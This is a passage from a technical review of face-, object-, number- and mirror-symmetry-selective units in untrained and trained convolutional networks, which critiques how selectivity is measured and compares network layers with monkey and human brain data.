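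This calculation rules out sampling noise, but it does not show that the units are strongly selective. With 200 images per class, a unit passes against another class if it responds more strongly to the face in 59.5% of random pairs of a face and an image from that class, where 50% would mean no preference. If the responses are Gaussian, that is a d-prime of about 0.34. A minor difference between the two sets of images could easily give a random filter a preference of this size.

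### One filter at 169 positions

The 43,264 units of Conv5 come from 256 filters, each applied at 169 positions. Baek and colleagues, who counted every position as a separate unit, found that no particular filter produced most of the face units. But neighbouring units have largely the same input. Their receptive fields are 163 pixels wide and centred 16 pixels apart, so two horizontal neighbours share 90% of their fields.

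If units qualified independently of each other, the number of face units in Conv5 would have a standard deviation of about 16 across networks. The reported value is 63, so the variance is 16 times larger. Face units that qualified in groups of 16 would produce this spread, and a typical network would then have only about 16 separate groups. This group size is a rough guide because random networks may also differ in how readily they produce face units. The overlap doesn't change the average share of face units, but it makes p-values too small when a test treats hundreds of units from one network as independent observations.

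Differences in selectivity between units with the same filter also hint at what the units detect. If a face and a unit shift together by the same distance, the response stays the same except near the image border. If a filter prefers faces at one position but not at another, that preference must therefore depend on which part of the picture falls there. Still, Baek and colleagues report that individual face units kept their preference over a fairly wide range of positions, sizes and rotations, similar to that of neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT).

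Whether a study finds a gradient across layers can depend on how it counts selective units. Lado and Dobs compared four measures of face selectivity in a 16-layer network trained to recognise both faces and objects. The difference-over-sum index classified up to 20% of single units as face-selective, while d-prime, the rank-sum test and a t-test each classified at most 3%. When they summarised each filter's responses over all positions as one number, d-prime classified the most, up to 35% of filters. Only the difference-over-sum index, which silent units and shifts in baseline can distort, rose clearly with depth.

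Lado and Dobs also tested how well the four measures agreed on the ranking of units. From the seventh convolutional layer on, agreement was lower in an untrained network than in a trained one, and it increased with depth only in the trained network. The choice of measure therefore matters more when deciding which units are face-selective in an untrained network than in a trained one.

### Monkey neurons, altered faces and new faces

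Several of the further analyses used a single network with 465 face units, nearly twice the average of 250. Baek and colleagues compared the d-prime values of these units with those of 158 neurons from monkey IT. The difference was not significant in a rank-sum test (p = 0.077), and they concluded that the two were comparable. However, it was significant in a second test, which compares whole distributions instead of typical ranks (p = 0.00025). The comparison also included only units that had already passed a selection test, so it does not show that the layer as a whole resembles IT.

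In the test of whole faces against parts, an intact face produced a stronger response than a scrambled one in 88% of pairs. This result adds little, because a unit qualified only if it responded more to faces than to other classes, including scrambled faces. The texforms, which preserve texture, are a better control because they played no part in the selection. Intact faces produced the stronger response in 83% of pairs with texforms, and responses to texforms were no stronger than responses to ordinary non-face images. The units therefore depend on how the parts of the picture are arranged, not only on local texture.

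Baek and colleagues tested the units on four further sets of faces to check that they did not merely fit the 200 original ones: 50 unused images from the original collection, 16 from earlier monkey experiments, 50 photographs from a public face collection and 50 computer-generated faces. In every set, the new faces produced stronger responses than non-face images in at least 73% of pairs. The 50 unused images are the cleanest test, since photographs from other collections may also differ from the non-face images in framing and contrast. Upside-down faces produced weaker responses than upright ones, as they do in monkeys. Turning an image upside down does not change its brightness or contrast, so neither can explain this effect.

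Face units also appeared when the group changed the standard deviation of the random weights to between 5% and 200% of its original value, and their number and selectivity stayed largely the same. This is weak evidence that the face preference is robust, because scaling the weights in a rectified network without biases only scales the responses, which changes neither their ranks nor d-prime. The networks did have random biases, so the result was not mathematically guaranteed.

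### Low-level differences that survive matching

Image classes matched for brightness, contrast, size and position can still differ in simple ways, such as their typical arrangement of light and dark. Frontal photographs of faces, for example, tend to be darker at the eyes than on the cheeks and forehead.

Consider a unit that only computes a weighted sum of pixels. The difference between its mean responses to faces and to another class is the weighted sum of the difference between the two average images:

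$$\bar R_{\text{face}} - \bar R_{\text{other}} = \sum_i w_i\,(\bar x_{i,\text{face}} - \bar x_{i,\text{other}})$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on pixel *i*, and $\bar x_i$ is the average value of that pixel in each class. If the average images differ at all, some random sets of weights will align with the difference and produce a preference for faces. This requires a receptive field large enough to cover the arrangement, but not a sequence of increasingly complex features. Units in Conv5 are not linear, so the formula only shows how little is needed for a weak preference.

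The preference for whole faces over texforms and for upright over inverted faces is compatible with this explanation, since texforms and inversion both disturb the typical arrangement. A direct test would compare Conv5 with a single layer of random filters that have equally large receptive fields. If that layer had as many face units, stacking layers would not be necessary to produce them.

The counts for the other classes also suggest that the images affect how many selective units appear. The network with 465 face units had 772 for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and only 7 for hands. Since the same random weights processed all the classes, the 110-fold difference between horns and hands must come from the stimuli. Another 7,776 units were classed as non-selective, which leaves some 34,000 in neither group. Many of these presumably responded unequally to the classes without preferring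 one of them to all the others.

Baek and colleagues give a related explanation. They propose that classes with a simple, consistent shape form tighter clusters in the network's responses, which makes selective units more likely. To test this, they presented images from 1,000 classes in the ImageNet collection to 50 random networks and found selective units for 39 classes. They measured clustering with the silhouette index,

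$$\text{SI} = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is the average distance from the images to the centre of their own class and *b* is the average distance between class centres. Classes with a higher index had more selective units (a correlation of 0.59), and none appeared for classes below 0.036. At that threshold, *a* is only 3.6% smaller than *b*, so even classes that overlap heavily can have selective units.

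This account helps explain why some classes have more units than others, but not the step between Conv2 and Conv3, because the cluster analysis covered only raw pixels and Conv5.

### Preferred images and face detection

To see what each unit responds to best, Baek and colleagues built its preferred image in two ways. In reverse correlation, they showed the network 2,500 images of bright and dark blurred spots, weighted each image by the unit's response and added them up. They then added new spots to the result and repeated the process 100 times. The other method used an image generator and a search algorithm. In each of 100 rounds, the algorithm kept the five images out of 50 that drove the unit most strongly and recombined and mutated the rest.

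The resulting pictures for face units looked like faces. But the generator was trained on natural photographs from ImageNet, so it tended to produce natural-looking shapes whatever the unit preferred. Its pictures are therefore weak evidence about an untrained network. Reverse correlation avoids this problem because it starts from plain spots.

Even so, the face-like pictures result partly from how Baek and colleagues chose the units. Reverse correlation recovers the weights of a linear unit. By the formula above, such a unit can prefer faces only if its weights correlate positively with the difference between the average face and the average of the other images, so its preferred image will tend to contain a faint average face. The measured resemblance was also modest. The group correlated each preferred image, pixel by pixel, with the 200 faces used to select the units. In the comparison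 with the least distinct class, a face unit's preferred image scored higher than the other unit's in only 58% of pairs.

They also tested whether the face units carry enough information to detect faces. They trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two classes from labelled examples, to separate faces from other images using the responses of the untrained network's 465 face units. It performed about as well as one that used all 43,264 units in Conv5, and better than one that used the same number of non-selective units.

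Units selective for other classes supported face detection about equally well. This is unsurprising with so few classes, since a unit that responds strongly to horns also helps separate horns from faces. Good detection therefore shows that the layer contains usable information about the classes, but not that this information comes specifically from face units.

### What changed after training

Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on three versions of ImageNet: the original, a reduced version of 500 classes without recognisable faces, and the original with an added class of faces. The original has faces in the background of many photographs but no face class. The face unit totals below apparently come from ten networks in each condition.

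| Training images | Face units | Change in number | Selectivity of face units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4,267 | – | – |
| Faces removed | 2,452 | −43% | Lower |
| Original ImageNet | 3,561 | −17% | Lower |
| Faces added | 3,585 | −16% | Higher |

Training reduced the number of face units in every condition. When the training set included faces, the remaining units were more selective and supported better face detection than those in the untrained network. The group suggests that training sharpens strongly tuned units and removes weakly tuned ones. But the added faces came from the study's own stimuli, so the gain may be partly due to training on those images.

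Ordinary ImageNet training lowered the selectivity of face units, contrary to the usual assumption that trained networks are more selective than untrained ones. But the untrained baseline can also vary considerably. If the 4,267 units come from ten networks, they averaged about 427 each, compared with 250 in the main analysis.

### A stricter test for category selectivity

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, disputed the claim that untrained networks have category-selective units. They tested 20 untrained networks, using four designs with five sets of random weights each. The designs included AlexNet and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and mixes information between them. A unit counted as selective for faces, bodies or scenes only if it responded more to that category than to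 each of the others, with a t-value (the difference between two means divided by its estimated error) above 7.

None of the untrained networks met this standard across faces, bodies and scenes, whereas trained networks did so reliably. (In their methods, Dipani and Ratan Murty write only that several untrained networks had no units above the threshold.) With a threshold of t > 3, untrained networks did have selective units, but the units' preferences did not consistently carry over to a separate set of 80 images each of faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Dipani and Ratan Murty conclude that training is essential for category selectivity.

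Much of the disagreement is due to the choice of threshold. With 288 images in each of the two categories, a t-value of 7 requires a difference of about 0.58 standard deviations, while a t-value of 3 requires only 0.25. The threshold used by Baek and colleagues corresponds to about 0.34, much closer to the lenient threshold than the strict one. Untrained units can therefore have preferences that are statistically reliable with hundreds of images but too small to pass the stricter test.

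The failure to generalise is harder to reconcile with the earlier results, in which face units did respond to new faces. The comparison classes may partly explain the difference, since a unit that responds more strongly to faces than to horns, flowers and chairs need not respond more strongly to faces than to bodies and scenes. The studies also differ in their starting weights, since Dipani and Ratan Murty used PyTorch's default settings. A decisive comparison would apply both tests to the same networks and images.

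A unit that passes the stricter test may still not be brain-like. Dipani and Ratan Murty used 515 photographs to compare face units in trained networks with the fusiform face area, a human brain region that responds strongly to faces. After correction for noise, the region's average responses had a median correlation of 0.98 between people. The best network fell short of the human level by 0.32. Two systems can therefore both prefer faces but respond very differently to individual images, so having a similar number of face units is weak evidence that an untrained network resembles the visual cortex.

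### Object units that tolerate a change of viewpoint

Recognising an object from different angles seems to require more than preferring one class of pictures. Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), in *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, looked for this ability in 20 untrained AlexNets. They rendered 3D models of nine kinds of object, again matching brightness, contrast, size and position, and selected units with the same rank-sum threshold.

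Most selective units in Conv5 preferred toilets (565 on average), sofas (339) or monitors (294). The other six classes, which included chairs, beds and tables, averaged only 32 units. As in the face study, classes that formed tighter clusters had more selective units (correlation 0.62). A two-dimensional plot of the responses showed clusters by class in Conv5 but not in the raw images. This is some evidence that the layers do more than pass on pixel similarities, although such a plot can miss consistent differences between average images.

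Cheon and colleagues then rotated the objects. Toilet units kept their preference over a range of about 105 degrees, wider than the range over which the rotated images resembled the front view pixel by pixel. Some units responded to only one viewpoint, while others responded about equally to five viewpoints from −60 to 60 degrees. The group called a unit viewpoint-invariant if a statistical test found no significant difference between its responses to the viewpoints. This definition is lenient because noise in a unit's responses can hide real differences.

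The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise an object from front views alone and tested it on other viewpoints. It did as well as a classifier trained on all viewpoints when its input came from viewpoint-invariant units, but its performance dropped with viewpoint-specific units.

The proposed mechanism is a random combination of simpler units. Suppose three Conv4 units respond to a toilet, one when it is seen from the left, one from the front and one from the right. A Conv5 unit that happens to have similar positive weights on these units will respond to all three views, whereas one with a large weight on the front-view unit will prefer the front. Cheon and colleagues traced the connections and found that viewpoint-specific units had stronger connections from Conv4 units with the same preferred angle, while viewpoint-invariant units had connections of similar strength from Conv4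 units with different preferred angles.

This is a plausible account of how the selected units work. But because the weights were random, the pattern does not show that the network tends to form such combinations. Selecting Conv5 units that prefer toilets also selects for weights that happen to favour toilet-preferring inputs. The same applies to invariance, so the tracing confirms how the selected units compute their responses more than it explains how common such units are.

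Cheon and colleagues report that the number of viewpoint-invariant units increased with depth, as did an invariance index, which measures how evenly a unit responds across viewpoints. For toilets, they found an average of 130 viewpoint-invariant units in Conv4 (0.20% of the layer) and 96 in Conv5 (0.22%). Viewpoint-specific toilet units made up 1.18% of Conv4 and 1.16% of Conv5. As with faces, the proportion of selective units changes very little from Conv4 to Conv5, even though the index continues to rise.

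### Number-selective units

Some units respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, found such units in a network trained only to recognise objects. The laboratory behind the face study then reported them in an AlexNet it described as untrained. According to a figure legend from the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), the researchers made this network by shuffling the weights of a trained AlexNet, not by drawing new random weights. Cheon and colleagues later described the laboratory's number-selective units as arising in a randomly initialised network.

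*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* summarises the suggested mechanism for number tuning, which combines units whose activity increases with number and units whose activity decreases. Suppose one unit responds to 2, 8, 16 and 30 dots with strengths of 1, 4, 5 and 5, and another with strengths of 5, 4, 2 and 0. Their sum is 6, 8, 7 and 5, which peaks at 8 dots although neither input does. Random weights will produce many such sums, so tuning to a number needs no learning if the increasing and decreasing units already exist.

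Those units may respond to something other than number. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* that number usually varies with continuous properties such as density and area. If dot size is fixed, four times as many dots cover four times the area. If total area is fixed instead, the dots shrink, but the total length of their outlines still doubles. An edge-sensitive random filter could therefore respond more to larger numbers of dots even in images that control for area.

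Researchers try to exclude such explanations by using several sets of dot patterns, each controlling for different properties. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* classified a unit as number-selective if its response varied significantly with number (p < 0.01) but showed no significant effect of stimulus set and no significant interaction between number and set. These tests can miss small effects, so the response of a unit that meets the criteria may still depend on area or density.

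The criterion is also much more permissive than the one for faces. If all the test results were independent and the units' responses were pure noise, just under 1% of units would qualify. In a layer the size of AlexNet's Conv5, that would be over 400 units, more than the average number of face units in the untrained network. Any claim about number units in an early or late layer should therefore be compared with this chance rate, not with zero.

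The tuning curves can look convincing even for units that qualify by chance. Researchers usually assign each unit to the number that produced its highest average response, then average all units with the same preferred number. Since these units all have their maximum at the same number, the average must peak there too, even if the responses are noise. A gradual decline on both sides of the peak is better evidence of tuning, because noise would leave the rest of the curve roughly flat.

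## Comparisons of the same network before and after training

An untrained network can have face-selective or number-selective units, but only a comparison with its trained counterpart shows what learning adds. Learning could raise selectivity in a layer, make selectivity rise more steeply with depth, or change what the units prefer. Researchers can detect a steeper rise only if they measure several layers, but many comparisons cover just one. For example, *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* notes that the studies of number units in object-trained and untrained networks both focused on the last convolutional layers.

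### Recognisable features in the last layer

Passi and colleagues compared four versions of their 11-layer network, which differ only in the weights that mix the channels. One version had random mixing weights in every layer. For the unsupervised version, they set the weights one layer at a time from 10,000 unlabelled photographs, using principal component analysis. This method finds the combinations of channels that vary most across images. They trained the supervised version to classify a million labelled photographs. In the fourth version, they applied principal component analysis only to the last layer and left the other ten random.

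People then did the matching task on channels of the last layer. For each of the 50 channels with the highest variance, the researchers took the 48 images with the highest responses and the 48 with the lowest, and split each set into two groups of 24 by alternating ranks. Each person completed two trials per channel, plus four checks in which one of the two options was identical to the group they had to match. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a check.

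| Version | People tested | People analysed | Mean accuracy | Points above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 46 | 35 | 68% | 18 |
| Unsupervised, last layer only | 44 | 33 | 60% | 10 |
| Unsupervised, all layers | 45 | 35 | 87% | 37 |
| Supervised | 48 | 38 | 96% | 46 |

The supervised network scored 46 points above chance and the untrained network scored 18, or 39% as much, so training accounted for the other 28 points. The supervised network also scored 9 points higher than the unsupervised one, but it saw 100 times as many images, so that difference cannot be attributed to the labels alone. In each group, between 21% and 25% of participants failed a check, so uneven exclusions are unlikely to explain the differences between networks.

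The experiment does not measure a slope across layers, because nobody judged channels from earlier layers. It does give a hint about depth. The version with only its last layer trained was 8 points less accurate than the fully untrained network, so the gain to 87% must have depended on learning in earlier layers.

The choice of channels may have favoured the unsupervised network. Principal component analysis ranks channels by variance, and people responded faster to the higher-ranked ones (the rank correlation with reaction time was 0.37). If these channels were also easier to match, a random sample of the layer's 256 channels would have given a lower score. Random mixing does not sort channels this way, so taking the top 50 probably helped the untrained network less. Passi and colleagues also seem to have tested only one untrained network, so it is unclear how much the 68% depends on the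 random draw.

Two further experiments in the same paper tested how useful the learned weights are, rather than how selective they make the units. When the group shuffled the unsupervised weights and then trained the network to classify images, the network learned no faster than from a random start. When they froze the first five layers during this training, accuracy dropped sharply if those layers had random weights but only slightly if they had unsupervised weights. The arrangement of the learned weights therefore mattered, even in the early layers.

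### Mirror-symmetric tuning in every layer

A change in slope does appear in Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, which covers every layer of a trained and an untrained AlexNet. In AL, a face-selective area of the macaque brain, many neurons respond similarly to the left and right profiles of a face but differently to a frontal view. The group looked for this pattern in networks, using 3D models of 25 objects in each of nine categories. They rendered each object from nine viewpoints between −90 and 90 degrees and equalised brightness and contrast.

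For each object and layer, they computed the dissimilarity $D_{j,k}$ between the responses to views *j* and *k*. With *n* views ordered from left to right, the mirror image of view *k* is view *n* + 1 − *k*. The index of mirror-symmetric tuning is the correlation between the table of dissimilarities and its mirrored version:

$$\text{index} = \operatorname{corr}\left(D_{j,k},\; D_{j,\,n+1-k}\right)$$

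If a layer responds identically to mirrored views but still distinguishes other views, the two tables are the same and the index is 1. If the dissimilarity simply grows with the angle between two views, the index is negative. For views at −90, −45, 45 and 90 degrees with dissimilarities equal to the angles between them, it is −0.81. (The group left out the frontal view, which is its own mirror image and would inflate the correlation.)

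In the trained AlexNet, the index for faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals stayed below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers, then jumped above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer. In the untrained AlexNet, it was roughly constant across layers, so training produced the jump.

Among the other categories, cars and boats had a high index from the first convolutional layer on, and in the early layers this did not depend on training. These objects look roughly symmetric from the side as well as from the front, so their mirrored views are already similar as images. Fruits and flowers, which have no clear plane of symmetry, had a low index even in the trained network's late layers. A researcher who tested only cars might therefore conclude that the tuning needs no learning, which is the opposite of what testing only faces would suggest.

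### What learning contributes and what pooling contributes

Farzmahdi and colleagues traced the step to two causes. The first is reflection equivariance, which means that mirroring the image mirrors the layer's map of responses without otherwise changing it. An ordinary filter lacks this property. For example, a filter for lines that lean left responds to different parts of a picture once the picture is mirrored.

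In the trained network, equivariance to left-right mirroring increased through the convolutional layers. In the untrained network, it started higher but then fell below the trained network's level. The group attributes the high starting value to the lack of strongly oriented filters among random first-layer weights. Here, training reversed the trend across layers, and comparing only the first layer would have suggested that training reduces equivariance.

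The second cause is pooling over the whole image. If mirroring an image only mirrors a channel's map, the map's average over all positions stays the same. The mirror-symmetric index was very similar when the group replaced the first fully connected layer with such an average. The architecture provides the pooling, and training provides most of the equivariance that makes the pooling effective. Neither is enough alone, so their contributions are not additive.

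The test images also contributed. With rendered objects or ordinary photographs, even the untrained network was more equivariant to upside-down mirroring than to a 90-degree rotation. When the group gave the untrained network random noise instead, all its equivariance scores fell to zero. The difference must therefore have come from the images, perhaps because mirroring preserves the balance of horizontal and vertical edges while a 90-degree rotation swaps them.

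To find out what in the training mattered, the group trained a smaller architecture on four sets of images:

| Training set | Classes | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 kinds of animal and vehicle, all roughly symmetric | Considerable |
| House-number digits | 10 digits, mostly asymmetric | Very low |
| Digits, half of them mirrored | 10 digits; a mirrored 7 still counts as a 7 | Considerable |
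| The same mirrored set | 20 classes; a mirrored 7 is a class of its own | Low |

The last two networks were trained on the same images and differed only in their labels. The tuning appeared when the task required the network to ignore mirroring, and it carried over to faces although none of the four sets has a face category. Comparing these two networks gives stronger evidence about the cause of the tuning than comparing a trained network with an untrained one, which changes everything about the weights at once.

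### What the reviewers questioned

In comments published with the paper, eLife's reviewers objected that the first version relied on two relatively weak architectures, AlexNet and VGG16, and included no brain data. Farzmahdi and colleagues responded by adding five networks and comparing layers with recordings from monkeys. In all the convolutional networks, the index peaked around the fully connected or average-pooling layers. A vision transformer did not show this pattern, so the result may not extend beyond convolutional networks.

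One reviewer pointed out that the new index made it hard to compare results with earlier work, which had correlated each layer's dissimilarities with an idealised mirror-symmetric table. The group replied that such a table also assumes particular distances between different objects, so a perfectly mirror-symmetric layer could still correlate poorly with it.

Another reviewer asked how the results fit with those of Baek and colleagues, who had reported mirror-symmetric face units in untrained networks. Farzmahdi and colleagues repeated that analysis and found such units, but many units that met the original criterion had asymmetric tuning. Under a stricter criterion, the first fully connected layer of a trained network had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units as the same layer of an untrained one. Training therefore increased the number of units with a property that also arises by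 chance, and it produced a pattern across the whole layer that the untrained network lacked.

The reviewers also pointed to VGGFace, a network similar to VGG16 but trained to identify people instead of objects. It had a lower index than VGG16. In VGG16, two views of one face differed more (a dissimilarity of 0.93) than two people seen from the same angle (0.58). In VGGFace, two views of one face differed less (0.70) than two people did (0.84). Training on identity made the layer more sensitive to who was shown and less sensitive to the viewpoint. Whether training raises or lowers selectivity can therefore depend on the kind of selectivity and the task.

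Dobs and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the task by training two networks with the same architecture, one on faces and the other on objects. According to the summary in *A tale of two lexica*, each network performed worse than the other on the task it had not been trained for. Farzmahdi and colleagues note that a network trained on both tasks developed separate specialisations for faces and objects. Because the two single-task networks share an architecture, the difference in their performance must come from training. But features they have in common could come from either training or architecture, and an untrained network is needed to determine which.

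### Training without faces

An untrained network lacks all visual experience. If it has weaker face selectivity than a trained one, the reason could be that it has never seen a face or that it has never learned about any objects. A network trained on everything except faces separates these explanations. If *S* is any measure of face selectivity, the total effect of training splits into two parts:

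$$S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{untrained}} = (S_{\text{no faces}} - S_{\text{untrained}}) + (S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{no faces}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of learning about other objects, and the second is the effect of adding faces. The two can have opposite signs. In the counts of face units by Baek and colleagues, training without faces lowered the count by 1,815. Training on the full image collection produced 1,109 more face units than training without faces, so the net loss was 706.

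In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared an AlexNet trained on photographs screened to exclude faces with a standard AlexNet trained on the full ImageNet collection. They removed every photograph in which a detection program or either of two human raters found a face, including the faces of other primates and cartoon figures. They then dropped categories with fewer than 640 remaining images, which left 662,619 images in 736 categories for training.

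A Conv5 channel counted as face-selective if its response, averaged over positions, was stronger to faces than to each of 204 kinds of object. The strength of the preference was the response to faces divided by the response to the next-best category.

| Measure | Trained without faces | Trained on full ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face-selective channels in Conv5 | 2 | 4 |
| Average response ratio, faces to next-best category | 1.29 | 3.63 |
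| Accuracy at recognising an image as a face | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 69.3% | 65.9% |
| Stronger response to upright than to inverted faces | Not significant | Yes |

The ratios correspond to difference-over-sum indices of 0.13 and 0.57. Five other networks trained without faces had one or two face channels each, again with a weaker preference, so the result does not depend on a single random initialization. Training with faces raised selectivity and seems to have changed its character, since only the standard network's face channels preferred upright faces. It did not make the network better at every task involving faces. Xu and colleagues suggest that experience with faces makes their representations more similar, so faces become easier to separate from objects but harder to tell apart by identity.

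The two networks differ in more than their exposure to faces, because the face-free set has only 52% as many images as the full one and about a quarter fewer categories. A control network trained on an equally small set that includes faces would show how much of the drop is due to the missing faces. The face-free set of Baek and colleagues has the same problem. Xu and colleagues also had no untrained network, so their data cannot show whether learning about other objects strengthens or weakens face selectivity. They searched for face channels only in Conv5.

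Findings from monkeys raised without seeing faces support the idea that seeing a category specifically affects selectivity for that category. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that their carers wore masks for the first year and dividers hid the other animals. Only the face-selective regions were missing, while regions selective for hands, bodies and scenes formed in the usual places. Because a monkey's brain differs from a random-weight network in many ways, this result is evidence about the role of faces in training, not about what architecture alone can do.

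### Adding faces after object training

In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained only the last layer of five object-trained networks to tell faces from objects. The networks then misclassified 13% to 20% of photographs of face-like objects as faces (pareidolia), compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. They also recognised inverted faces 5 to 8 percentage points less often than upright ones.

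To test whether animal faces caused these effects, the group trained new networks on a smaller collection without images of people, once with animals and once without. Without the animals, the pareidolia effect was no longer significant in two of the five networks. It remained in the other three but fell from 13 to 5 points in one of them, ResNet101. The inversion effect fell by an average of 1.5 points and changed clearly only in ResNet101. Learned animal features may therefore contribute to both effects in some architectures.

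The first experiment is a weaker test of training without faces. Zhao and colleagues state that blurring left no visible human faces in the ImageNet photographs. But Farzmahdi and colleagues note that faces appear in ImageNet by coincidence, and Xu and colleagues had to screen the collection to remove them.

A more basic limitation is that the last layer of all these networks was trained on nearly 13,000 photographs with faces, so a preference for upright faces could have arisen in that layer. This may explain why Xu and colleagues found no inversion effect, since they measured responses in channels never trained on faces. Saxe and colleagues showed that random features can also support a reasonably accurate classifier, so the same retraining might produce some inversion effect on top of random layers. Without a test of this, the experiment shows that object-trained features are sufficient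 for these effects but not that object training is necessary.

Pareidolia may also depend on which tasks a network learns. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained networks on combinations of face and object tasks. They compared the networks with human behaviour and brain activity to test whether pareidolia results from optimising a network for both faces and objects.

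### Trained hidden units as object detectors

A comparison can also overstate the trained network's selectivity. Gale and colleagues applied several selectivity measures to the same hidden units of a trained AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. One measure, precision, is the share of the most common class among the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly. A unit in the first fully connected layer had a precision of 0.98 because 59 of its top 60 images showed monarch butterflies. Its difference-over-sum index was 0.92.

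The evidence for a butterfly detector is weaker than these scores suggest. The top 60 images covered only 5% of the collection's 1,241 monarchs, and 72 monarchs produced no response at all. Gale and colleagues also chose the threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, by maximizing the sum of the share of monarchs above it and the share of other images below it. They report that more than 99% of the images above this threshold were not monarchs.

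That figure is partly so high because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. A unit that responded to every monarch and to 10% of all other images would be wrong in 98% of its responses. With six classes of equal size, as in the study of untrained face units, the same unit would be wrong in a third of its responses. A trained unit tested on ImageNet can therefore look like a worse detector than an untrained unit tested on six classes, even if the trained unit separates its preferred class better.

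The measure also affects whether selectivity appears to rise across the trained network's layers. On average, the difference-over-sum index was much higher in the fully connected hidden layers than in Conv5. Human judgements did not show a rise from Conv5 to the first fully connected layer. Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly drive each unit and asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the judges said yes for 4.3% of units in Conv5, 3.1% in the first fully connected layer and 59.3% in the output layer. The high figure for the output layer is expected, because training assigns each output unit to a class.

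This need not conflict with the 96% accuracy that Passi and colleagues found for a trained network's last layer, because their participants only had to match groups of images. A channel that responds to striped textures would be easy to match even if its images shared no object. Training can therefore make features much easier to recognise without turning hidden units into object detectors. Gale and colleagues tested only trained networks, so it is unclear how much a stricter measure would change the difference between trained and untrained ones.

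### Scrambled images before and after training

Graded stimuli could help separate these possibilities, but each experiment with altered images described so far covers only part of the comparison. Baek and colleagues tested scrambled faces and texforms on face units in one late layer of an untrained network. Farzmahdi and colleagues tested scrambled objects on a trained network. They kept only the quarter of each object's pixels that contributed most to the responses of mirror-symmetric units and moved those pieces to random places. The mirror-symmetric tuning in the first fully connected layer largely persisted.

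Tuning for most of these objects appeared only with training and only in a late layer, yet it depended mainly on local features. Comparing scrambled and intact objects could therefore miss a learned property that does not depend on the overall arrangement. It could also lead researchers to mistake an untrained property for a learned one, because larger receptive fields can make a random network's late layers more sensitive to scrambling than its early ones.

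A complete test would present the same series of images, from scrambled to intact or from texture to object, to a network before and after training, and record which images produce the stronger response in each layer. Training could change a layer's preference from scrambled to intact images, and the size of the difference between responses alone would not show that change.

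## Brain recordings: do untrained layers match cortical areas in the right order?

Brain recordings test the other form of the hierarchy claim, that early layers resemble early sensory areas and late layers resemble later ones. Untrained vision networks predict activity in several visual areas better than chance, and one predicted V1 activity better than its trained counterpart did. But their layers usually don't match the visual areas in order, and in some experiments the order is reversed. Hearing may be an exception, since the layers of a random network seemed to follow the auditory hierarchy. In language, features as simple as sentence length can account for an untrained network's success in predicting brain activity.

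### Predicting an area and ordering the areas

Let *S(l, a)* be the score of layer *l* for brain area *a*, from either an encoding model or RSA. How well the network matches the area, and which layer matches it best, are then

$$S_{\max}(a) = \max_l S(l,a), \qquad l^*(a) = \arg\max_l S(l,a)$$

The layer-to-area ordering is the correlation between the best layer $l^*(a)$ and the area's position in the brain's processing sequence. Doubling every score leaves the ordering unchanged, so a network can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as in these two hypothetical networks:

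| Network | Area | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | V1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| A | IT | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| B | V1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| B | IT | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Network A predicts both cortical areas far better than Network B, but its first layer is the best match for both. Network B predicts the areas poorly, but its layers match them in the right order.

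Reporting only the best layer also leaves out its margin over the others. If all layers score between 0.100 and 0.102, which one comes out best depends largely on noise. An ordering score near zero, or even a reversed ordering, may then mean only that the layers hardly differ.

### Five versions of one network

In *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) compared five versions of an eight-layer network based on AlexNet with recordings from 15 people. Each person viewed the same 118 photographs of objects during fMRI and during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. The fMRI data show where in the brain a pattern of responses occurs, and the MEG data show when.

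For each layer, the group used RSA to find when the MEG signal matched it best. In the object-trained network, later layers had later best matches, between about 100 and 160 milliseconds after the image appeared. The table gives the rank correlation between layer number and peak time for all five versions.

| Network | Training | Layer number and peak time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | 900,000 photographs in 683 object categories | 0.35 |
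| Scene | As many photographs in 216 scene categories | 0.44 |
| Random-label | Object photographs with randomly assigned labels | Near 0 |
| Noise | Blurred noise images with random labels | Near 0 |
| Untrained | None | −0.60 |

Every layer of the untrained network helped predict the MEG signal, so the architecture alone produced some similarity to the brain. But the order was reversed, with later layers peaking earlier. One possible reason, which Cichy and colleagues did not test, is that the late random layers kept only coarse differences between images, such as overall brightness, which the brain also registers early.

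The fMRI analysis covered V1, IT and two parietal areas on a second visual pathway. It used the 100 most responsive voxels from each region, so differences in region size cannot explain the results. The untrained network matched V1 better than the object-trained network did, but it matched IT and the parietal areas worse.

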